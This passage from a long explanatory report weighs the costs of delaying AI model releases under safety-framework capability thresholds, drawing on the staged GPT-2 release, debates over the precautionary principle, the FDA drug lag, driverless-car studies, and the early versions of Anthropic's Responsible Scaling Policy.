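# The costs of delayed AI deployment under capability thresholds

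## The argument that delay has victims, and what a capability threshold does

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular model abilities require and what happens if those safeguards are missing. A capability threshold is an ability that a framework names in advance, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Companies may delay a model that crosses a threshold, release it only to selected users, or never release it. Critics argue that holding a model back also does harm, because patients, scientists and workers would have benefited from it sooner. The cost of delay is what those people would have gained from an earlier release, minus what they gained from the next best model available.

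An early case came about four years before the frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), along with the training code and data. Its policy director, Jack Clark, wrote in a statement carried by The Next Web that OpenAI feared people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". He called the decision an experiment. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

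OpenAI and its research partners used the time to study the model. A Cornell University team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version that had been public since August. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It gave the small difference in credibility scores as a reason to release the full model. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20.

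Nobody seems to have measured what the nine months cost. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, lists help with prose, poetry and programming among the benefits of such models. Some of that help arrived anyway: by July an outside developer had built a code-completion tool based on GPT-2. The 0.19-point gap also cuts both ways. If the full model was barely more convincing than the one people could already download, releasing it added little danger, and withholding it from August to November took little away. (Credibility is a rough stand-in for usefulness, but it is the figure there is.)

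People who were close to the decision still disagree about it. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI also chose a staged release for one of its own models, applauded the gradual approach in MIT Technology Review but doubted that the fanfare was warranted. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* called GPT-2 a case of "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, rejected that history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported his concern that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Both sides had a stake in the verdict. Hardly anyone misused the weak model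 during the nine months, but that cannot settle the disagreement, because one would expect the same result whether the danger was imaginary or the staged release had worked.

### The critique of precaution

The dispute over burdens of proof is much older than language models. It concerns the precautionary principle, the rule that an activity should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, or that uncertainty about harm is no reason to permit it. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, attacked this principle four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, argued that people learn what is dangerous by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If nobody may run a trial without a guarantee against error, this learning stops, and old hazards that a new technology would have removed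 remain. No one can provide that guarantee, because proving that no harm will occur means ruling out one hypothetical after another.

The letter already distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a harm before it happens, from resilience, which means being able to recover from a harm and learn from it afterwards. Wildavsky later built a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), on this distinction. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but held that resilience is usually the better strategy. The book's introduction discusses what he called the jogger's dilemma. Running raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the runner's life, so runners can't get the long-term benefit without taking the short-term risk.

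Wildavsky tied safety to growth because resilience costs money. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites an estimate by the writer Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income does about as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, slowing a useful technology leads to deaths even when the technology has nothing to do with medicine. The estimate deserves some suspicion because good health also helps people earn more.

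John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the argument a more usable form in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They describe risk-risk tradeoffs, in which a regulator trying to reduce one risk (the target risk) raises another (the countervailing risk). The new risk may be of the same kind or a different kind, and it may fall on the same people or on others. Suppose a developer withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws so that criminals cannot use it. Defenders lose the tool too, and some flaws stay open for longer. The target and countervailing risks are both cyberattacks, and the developer has to estimate whether withholding the model raises or lowers the total risk.

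Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at Chicago, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle, applied consistently, rules out every option, including doing nothing. The version governments agreed to at Rio in 1992 was weaker. It said only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Activists and scientists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, an article published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein added that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. He objects to it because every option creates some risk. A government that permits nuclear power accepts the risk of an accident, while one that forbids it may burn more coal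 and accept the deaths from dirty air. Sunstein writes that the principle "leads in no direction at all", and argues that people find it useful only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the rest.

This argument applies less to AI frameworks than their critics tend to suppose. A developer with a capability threshold releases every model below it by default, without anyone having to prove the model harmless first, so the charge of paralysis is wrong. The complaint that these frameworks ignore the risks of delay may still hold, because a threshold defined only by danger doesn't prompt the developer to consider who is harmed by waiting.

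In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer turned the critique into a default rule that people should be free to experiment unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that most problems should be dealt with as they appear. He argued that if a society plans around worst cases, the best cases will never happen. Much of the dispute over AI is about what would count as a compelling case and who has to make it.

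### Why the victims are hard to see

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will give freely to save a particular sick child but resist a small tax that would prevent more deaths among strangers. The strangers are statistical victims, meaning that some of them will die but nobody can tell which. The victims of delay are harder still to picture because nobody can identify them even afterwards, since a death certificate lists the disease but not the treatment that a scientist would have found a year earlier with a better tool.

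This biases officials towards delay. An official who approves a product that kills people can expect hearings and lawsuits, while one who delays a product that would have saved as many can expect very few consequences. Critics of drug regulation have complained about this for decades. The psychological tendencies Sunstein describes also favour delay. People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of equal size, and they see a benefit that never arrived as a missed gain. They fear whatever comes easily to mind, and they tend to focus on a bad outcome without asking how probable it is.

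The argument is weaker for AI companies than for government agencies, for two reasons. First, a company that holds back a finished model loses revenue every month, so it has a strong reason to notice the harm from waiting, or at least the lost benefits that customers would have paid for. Second, the people saved by caution can be just as hard to identify as the people harmed by delay. If a precaution removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, a company that skips it will almost certainly see no disaster, and one that takes it will never know whom it saved, so companies are tempted to take too little care.

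### The argument reaches AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented as a form of murder. He also listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. He is right that inaction has victims, which is also Wildavsky's point. But his case against any particular delay is incomplete, because he didn't estimate how many lives earlier release would save or how many it might endanger.

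Others have applied Wildavsky to AI with more care. An essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that safety "has to be searched for" and that the search cannot be separated from progress in AI. It favours openly available models, arguing that a system whose parts never face risk cannot adapt to new dangers. OpenAI makes a similar case for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in small steps, watching how people use them, and fixing what goes wrong. This reasoning holds as long as the steps are small and the mistakes are survivable. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that he doubted the steps are small, since one system may differ a great deal from the one before.

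Opponents of a moratorium on AI development also argue from the burden of proof. Governments do not halt most new technologies, so anyone who wants to halt this one should show that the benefits of a halt would clearly exceed the costs. Opponents want a wide margin because cost estimates tend to overlook the indirect harm of a ban. But if the estimates are too low, the remedy is to raise them, and someone who has already done so counts the indirect harm twice by also demanding a wide margin.

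### How a threshold works

A framework divides the release decision into steps. The developer first names a dangerous ability and sets a threshold for it, such as being able to guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen. Staff or outside experts test for that ability during and after training. If the results fall clearly below the threshold, the developer releases the model with ordinary protections. If the results reach the threshold, or come too close for testers to rule out that the model has reached it, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place, such as filters on requests, limits on who may use the model, or tighter security around the model files. The developer then releases the model if those safeguards work well enough and otherwise waits. For a time, Anthropic promised to pause in that case.

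Developers have options between full release and no release. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI anticipated models whose risks might be unacceptable "even relative to benefits", and mentioned restricting them to trusted users or releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These options reduce the harm from delay, since the people with the most to gain may get access early.

Any such rule can lead a developer to release a model that does serious harm (wrongful release) or hold back one that would have done good on balance (wrongful delay). Lowering the threshold reduces wrongful releases but increases wrongful delays, and raising it does the opposite. Only better tests and safeguards reduce both. A harmful release tends to come to light, but a model that nobody could use leaves no record of the good it would have done, so a developer may wrongly delay models for years without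 learning of it.

Whether a release is wrongful depends on what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. OpenAI reasoned this way in November 2019, when it compared the full GPT-2 with the version already in circulation. The test is sensible, but a known weakness is that if every developer compares its new model with the latest one on the market, each release can look harmless while the total risk climbs. Critics of delay easily forget that the same logic applies to benefits. If a rival's model does nearly as much for a patient or a programmer, they lose little when this one is withheld.

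### When waiting pays

Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of Wildavsky's ideas from a free-market advocacy group, gives his minimum test for a safety rule: it must save more people than it kills. For a delayed model the test comes down to one line. Delay pays if

(reduction in the chance of disaster) × (loss in a disaster) > (benefit per month) × (months of delay).

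The left side is the harm that waiting is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of delay. Dividing the cost of delay by the loss from a disaster gives the break-even point, the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster that justifies waiting.

Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a month beyond what existing models save, and its developer holds it back for three months. During the delay, 3,000 people die whom the model would have saved. To offset those deaths, the delay must lower the probability of a disaster, and the number of percentage points required depends on how many people the disaster would kill.

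| Deaths in the disaster (invented) | Reduction in its probability needed to justify a delay that costs 3,000 lives |
|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 30% |

A three-month delay to avert a disaster that would kill ten million people is worth it if it lowers the risk by about one chance in 3,300. If the disaster would kill ten thousand, the delay would have to cut the risk from 35 percent to 5 percent, for example, which is a large reduction for a three-month delay. If it would kill fewer than 3,000, the delay isn't worth it even if it prevents a disaster that was otherwise certain. So two people who agree on every medical benefit can reach opposite conclusions because they have disasters of different sizes in mind.

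The first term, the reduction in risk, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the developer does with the time. If engineers build a filter that stops most dangerous requests, the reduction may be large. If the developer releases the model unchanged after three months, the delay postpones the disaster but probably doesn't make it less likely. Delay can even raise the risk, for example when a less careful competitor takes the customers in the meantime. Each further month also needs its own justification. With the same invented benefit and a disaster that kills ten million people, a fourth month must lower the risk by another 0.01 percentage points, which is usually harder because developers tend to make the easy repairs first. Nick Bostrom has worked out a far more elaborate version of this problem for the arrival of superintelligence.

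The rule has limits as an ethical guide. It treats a thousand deaths spread over many hospitals as equal to a thousand in one event, and it does not account for who gains and who bears the risk. It also assumes that someone can quantify the chance of disaster.

### The exception for catastrophe

Even in 2003, Sunstein granted that it makes sense to spend money against a small chance of disaster, and he cited asbestos among the hazards to which governments had responded too slowly. In later work, mainly the article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he defended a narrower precautionary principle. Under this principle, if the worst outcome would be catastrophic, regulators may take special measures against it even when they cannot assign it a reliable probability, as long as they consider what the measures cost and what dangers they create. If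 a harm would be irreversible, it is worth paying something to keep the choice open, much as an investor pays for an option.

Irreversibility is the main reply to the line of argument from Wildavsky to Andreessen, because people can learn from an error only if some of them survive it with the means to put things right. It also matters for how a developer releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if it causes problems, but once the company has published the parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it cannot recall the copies.

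One weakness of the break-even rule is that anyone can imagine a catastrophe. It shares this weakness with the precautionary principle, which Wildavsky and Wildavsky compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite loss should outweigh everything else. If the disaster is the death of everyone alive, the break-even rule justifies giving up the 3,000 lives in the invented example for a reduction in risk of less than one in two million, which is too small for any test to detect. A critic of delay can also describe a pandemic that the withheld model would have helped to stop, and neither side has measurements to support its scenario.

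The exception therefore needs to require some evidence before a feared disaster counts. For anticipation to work, Wildavsky argued, people must know what harm to expect, how probable it is, and what remedy would be effective. In his 1979 letter he was willing to guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and leave the rest to resilience. A short list of capability thresholds, each with a test and a matching safeguard, comes fairly close to that. The test provides evidence that the model has the ability, and trials of the safeguard can show whether the remedy works. Neither measures how likely it is that anyone will use the ability to do harm, or how many people would have been better off with the model in the meantime.

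## Drug approval and driverless cars, where the cost of delay has been counted

Most of the figures used to argue for earlier release come from medicines and driverless cars. Economists have been estimating the cost of slow drug approval in the United States since the early 1970s. The best-known estimate for driverless cars dates from 2017, before companies had much of a safety record to measure.

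### The 1962 law and the drug lag

Until 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that it was safe. The company could begin sales if the agency did not object within a fixed period. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed the time limit, required companies to also prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA power over drug trials. The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), illustrates the burden with applications from one manufacturer, Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes for an anaesthetic in 1968.

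Congress acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked its sale in America because she considered the testing inadequate. Doctors there had still received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients, according to Seidman, and ten American women who took them early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. Thalidomide is the standard example of the benefits of caution, but it supports the 1962 law less directly than people tend to assume, because Kelsey stopped the drug under the old safety rules. The law's new controls on experimental use addressed what had gone wrong in America, but the requirement to prove that a drug works, which became the expensive part, had little to do with thalidomide.

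After 1962 far fewer new drugs reached American patients, and some arrived years after Europeans had them. Critics called this the drug lag.

### Peltzman's estimate

The most influential attempt to estimate the law's cost is Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, which counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs built on a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the number would have fallen without the law, Peltzman used data up to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. He attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the law.

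The harm from losing 25 drugs a year depends on how much they were worth. To estimate this, he used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. From the prices and market shares of new drugs, he estimated that the drugs introduced in a single year gave consumers $51.9 million of surplus annually before the law and $9.9 million after it. Patients use a drug for many years, so the $42 million shortfall from each year's new drugs recurs annually. Discounted at 10 percent a year, it comes to $420 million for every year the law was in force.

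That figure assumes doctors had judged the drugs correctly, which supporters of the law denied. Peltzman tested the assumption by tracking demand over time. If advertising had fooled doctors, they should have prescribed the new drugs less as they saw the results. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held an average of 8.3 percent of their markets one year after launch and the same share three years later. In hospitals, where expert committees often chose which drugs to use, the new ones at first made up 5.6 percent of sales in their categories, against 14 percent elsewhere, but by the fourth year the hospital share had almost caught up. From a deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's drug reviews, Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers $139 million a year on ineffective drugs, or $56 million after allowing for doctors who stopped prescribing them.

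He ultimately estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in forgone benefits and another $50 million because old drugs faced less competition. After subtracting the savings, he compared the effect to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescriptions.

Peltzman's estimate is in dollars, not lives, and he warned readers to treat it as an order of magnitude. Much of the loss comes from drugs that companies never developed because approval had become so expensive, so nobody can convert the estimate into a cost per month of delay. He also wrote that the method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, which matters for arguments about AI because capability thresholds exist for the unusually harmful cases. He analysed those drugs separately and concluded that they added to the loss, but that analysis required guesses about how many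 future thalidomides the law would prevent and which breakthroughs it would delay.

### How much of the decline was the law's doing

Peltzman's equation did not account for the difficulty of finding new drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), objected that he had attributed to the law everything his equation could not explain. Chemists might have run out of easy discoveries after the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful whatever Congress did, and better safety science might have made testing more expensive.

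They used Britain to separate these causes. British companies worked with the same science and faced the same scandal, but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the regulation, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. More careful versions of the calculation gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which is a little over a third of the total increase in cost.

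Grabowski and colleagues chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect. For example, British companies also developed drugs for sale in America, so the American law may have caused some of the British decline. Peltzman probably overestimated the law's effect, but Grabowski and colleagues still found a large one under these assumptions.

Peltzman's measure of benefit is harder to defend. Doctors choose prescription drugs for patients without paying for them, and rely heavily on what the manufacturers tell them, as Seidman points out. At a 1973 Senate hearing, the chairman, Gaylord Nelson, named a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought they should hardly use it. If doctors keep prescribing a poor drug out of habit, his test counts the habit as evidence that the drug works. An economist on the staff of a federal review panel later concluded that the evidence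 did not allow a firm judgment about the law's overall effect on consumers.

### Wardell's comparison with Britain

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, avoided the problem by looking at the drugs themselves. By his count, which Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one introduced in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs available in only one country, surveyed doctors in both, and compared the harm from side effects. He found that Britain had benefited from having effective drugs sooner and had suffered little harm from adverse reactions as a result. He concluded that, on balance, American caution had done more harm than good.

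The FDA took this more seriously than Peltzman's economics. In 1973 its officials had told Nelson's committee that no condition was treated better abroad than in America. The following year Richard Crout, the director of its Bureau of Drugs, took that back and said the legal standards made some drug lag inevitable. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one reviewer, who distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block them. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency approved and, as far as he could discover, none on a drug it had failed to approve.

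One of Wardell's and Peltzman's examples was practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain but not in America. It suited some patients with asthma who could not take the American alternative. But in the mid-1970s its manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes, in some cases blinding them. In 1973 practolol would have been counted among the benefits that Americans were missing, but by 1976 it had to be counted among the harms they had avoided.

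Wardell wanted to keep drug regulation but release new drugs earlier, at first only to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor the patients, and widen access as evidence came in. AI developers do something similar when they give a restricted model to selected users. But unlike a hospital, which can examine every patient who takes a drug, a developer may never learn what a user did with the model's answer.

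### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was close to a test of the critics' case. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to decide on most applications within deadlines that fell to between six and ten months. The standard of proof stayed the same, so the act mainly changed the waiting time.

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated the benefits and harms of faster drug review in life-years. Earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Drugs submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Philipson and colleagues called that figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to faster review and assumed that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Even so, the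 gains were at least three times the losses. The margin was narrower in a later calculation in money by Philipson and Sun, who found that faster review was worth $18–31 billion and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion.

These upper bounds are less reliable than they seem because they rest on voluntary reports to the FDA from doctors, patients and companies, and most side effects are never reported. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved in 1999 and Merck withdrew in 2004, shows how much this can matter. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues used patient records from a large Californian health insurer to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of those patients died, a rate they thought plausible, the drug killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people.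 If each death took only ten years of life, the total loss was at least 390,000 life-years, which is more than the highest estimate of the life-years gained from faster reviews.

So one drug can reverse the result for a whole programme. An FDA official correctly objected that the death toll was estimated with a mathematical model, not counted from actual patients. The deaths can also be blamed on the 1992 act only if a slower review would have caught the danger, and nobody has shown that a few more months would have been enough. But doubt about who was to blame does not make the old upper bound a safe guide to how much harm an approved drug can do.

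Other researchers tested more directly whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The economist Mary Olson found that drugs with shorter reviews later had more reports of serious side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last weeks before a review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn from the market later or have other serious safety problems. This is better evidence than simply comparing fast and slow reviews, because reviewers tend to hurry drugs for very sick patients, who have more complications on any drug. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, however, found no clear link between review time and side effects after accounting for differences among drugs and patients.

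Carpenter's result suggests a distinction between two ways of speeding up review. The FDA could use the fees to hire more reviewers and do the same work sooner, without reducing patient safety. But a deadline can also make reviewers stop before they have finished, which exposes patients to any risks the reviewers had not yet checked for.

### Setting the threshold by the disease

The studies so far examine whether the FDA was too slow in general. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines how much evidence the agency should demand for each disease. It uses Bayesian decision analysis, which weights the harm from each possible mistake by its probability to find the rule with the lowest expected harm.

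In a clinical trial, the two mistakes are passing a useless drug by luck and failing a good one. By convention, regulators set the bar so that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. This approval threshold is a standard of evidence, and differs from the capability thresholds in AI frameworks. In its simplest form the expected harm of using a given threshold is

(1 − p) × α × A + p × β × M.

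Here p is the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. The threshold α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a good drug fails. A is the harm from approving a useless drug, and M is the harm from rejecting a good one. Raising α lowers β, so a more lenient threshold means approving more useless drugs and rejecting fewer good ones. The threshold is best when relaxing it slightly more would add as much expected harm from useless drugs as it would remove from rejected good ones.

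Isakov and colleagues set A and M using data from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which estimates how much healthy life Americans lose to each illness. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, so A depends mainly on how bad those are. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with their disease, so M is higher for deadlier or more disabling diseases.

A hypothetical trial shows how strongly the answer depends on the ratio of the two harms. The drug has a 50 percent chance of working, and with the usual 2.5 percent significance threshold, the trial would detect a working drug 90 percent of the time.

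| Harm from rejecting a good drug, relative to approving a useless one | Best threshold (α) | Good drugs rejected (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as great | 18% | 1% |
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| One third as great | 2.5% | 10% |
| One tenth as great | 1% | 18% |

In this example, the conventional threshold is right only if approving a useless drug does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That ratio may be reasonable for a mild condition with several existing treatments, but it is hard to defend for a disease that kills most patients within a year.

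The published results follow the same pattern. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the earlier working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* put the best threshold at 27.9 percent, eleven times the conventional one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than the convention, at 1.2 percent according to an article from FEE, a free-market advocacy group. By this analysis, the FDA was too cautious about pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about prostate cancer, so making it faster or slower across the board would improve one decision and worsen the other.

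FEE argues that even these figures understate the cost of caution, because the model treats the supply of drugs to test as fixed. Stricter trials are larger and more expensive, so companies that have to pay for them will develop fewer drugs. Peltzman had tried to measure this effect.

A 27.9 percent threshold can also be too loose. If half of all candidate drugs are useless, it lets through 14 of every 50 useless ones, alongside nearly all the good ones. If nine in ten are useless, it lets through 25 useless drugs for every 10 good ones, and patients with a deadly disease would mostly be taking drugs that do nothing. The best threshold would be lower in that case, so it depends on p as well as on the two harms. The FDA has recently become more open to using such prior information. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's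 draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats the prior as information from before the study, not as subjective belief. There is plenty of such information for drugs, since companies have tested thousands of them.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, many of them because a driver was drunk, tired or distracted. Driverless cars would save lives even if they were only slightly safer than human drivers. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, examines how waiting for much safer cars would affect road deaths. It compares releasing the cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

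RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared early release with waiting in 500 scenarios, because no one could know how fast people would adopt the cars or how fast the cars would improve. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported. Over 30 years, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any scenario. The results ranged from about the same number of deaths under both policies to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting.

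Very little of that half million comes from the cars being 10 percent safer. If such cars did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 350 of the 35,000 annual deaths. If cars that were 90 percent safer did half of all driving, they would prevent nearly 16,000. Saving many more lives therefore depends on the cars becoming common and very safe sooner than they otherwise would. Early release has this effect in the model because cars are assumed to improve faster once they are on the road. If they are also safer than human drivers from the first day, it is hard to see how waiting could save more lives. The scenarios are useful for showing how many lives a delay might lose, but the finding that early release is better depends heavily on the assumption of faster improvement. If engineers can learn nearly as much from simulators and small test fleets, waiting would lose far fewer lives.

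The early-release policy also depends on knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer, and earlier RAND research suggests that nobody could know this before release. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), RAND's announcement of the study, says that proving safety by road tests before release would take decades or longer. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If an event has not occurred in N trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/N. A fleet would therefore have to drive some 270 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, and roughly 50 billion miles to establish a 10 percent improvement. A regulator who wanted to follow the RAND policy would have to release the cars on weaker evidence and monitor the results.

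The public might lose patience with driverless cars that are released early. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. If one bad crash can shut down a fleet, releasing cars too early may delay their benefits more than waiting would.

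Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a sister company of Google, published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They compared the cars' crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

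The study's authors work for the company. The comparison also depends on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers never report, although serious crashes are much less likely to go unreported. The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over that distance. Injuries are common enough to count, and the injury results give good reason to think the cars would prevent deaths too.

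On this evidence, a city that kept Waymo out probably accepted injuries that the cars would have prevented. The evidence for the RAND policy is weaker, because Waymo's measured advantage is close to the safety level the cautious policy would have waited for, and the company reached it through years of testing and gradual expansion city by city. Nobody has run a large fleet of cars that were only 10 percent safer than people to see how quickly they improved.

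### When both errors can be counted

Counting works in these two fields because the same kind of harm happens repeatedly. Thousands of patients take the same pill for the same disease, and cars cover millions of similar miles. Some harms from AI models also recur, such as bad medical advice, faulty code and fraud, and developers could in principle count them and adjust their safeguards in response. The disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent have no such record. Three years without one would show only that the chance of a disaster was below about 8 percent a month, by the same 3/N rule that applies to the cars. That bound is too loose for a developer to tell a negligible risk from an intolerable one.

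Drugs and cars also do limited damage before someone can stop them. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it, or sometimes their unborn children, and a faulty car harms whoever is in or near it. Vioxx was about as bad as a failure of drug approval gets, and it alone was enough to overturn an estimate of the benefits from a whole programme. An average that one drug can reverse is even less useful for judging a technology whose worst failure might kill far more people than Vioxx did. A biological weapon built with an AI model's help would also kill people who had never used the model, and recalling the model would not help once the disease was spreading.

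Before the FDA decides on a drug, it sees results from trials that compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, to measure the drug's effect. Developers can run similar experiments on some of the abilities they fear, by giving a model to one group of volunteers and withholding it from another. But these experiments measure what volunteers can do in a safe setting, and the volunteers are not a representative sample of terrorists. The benefits are easier to study. A developer with a restricted model could randomly choose which interested laboratories get it first, then compare their results with those of the other laboratories after six months. The difference would be the closest thing to a measurement of the benefits lost to delay.

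Isakov and colleagues could set a different threshold for each disease because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses. The same release reaches the cancer researcher, who may lose a great deal by waiting a month, and the student who wants help with an essay and has several other models to choose from. A single threshold for all these uses will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Restricting a model to trusted users gives a developer only part of the FDA's ability to decide use by use.

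The FDA also sells no products and can compel companies to hand over their data. Under a safety framework, the company that built the model usually designs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release it. The company could still publish an estimate of both errors, as Philipson and colleagues did for the FDA, and let outsiders dispute the figures.

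## Anthropic's policy, from a promise to pause to a weighing of benefits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions. In the early ones, Anthropic promised to hold a dangerous model back until its safeguards were ready. Since February 2026 it has limited that promise to certain circumstances, and it now publishes regular reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

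### What the early versions promised

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's original promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which protected against both misuse by customers and theft of the model files. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it.

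If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If no such measure worked, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If it could not protect the model's files from theft, it would delete them and pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

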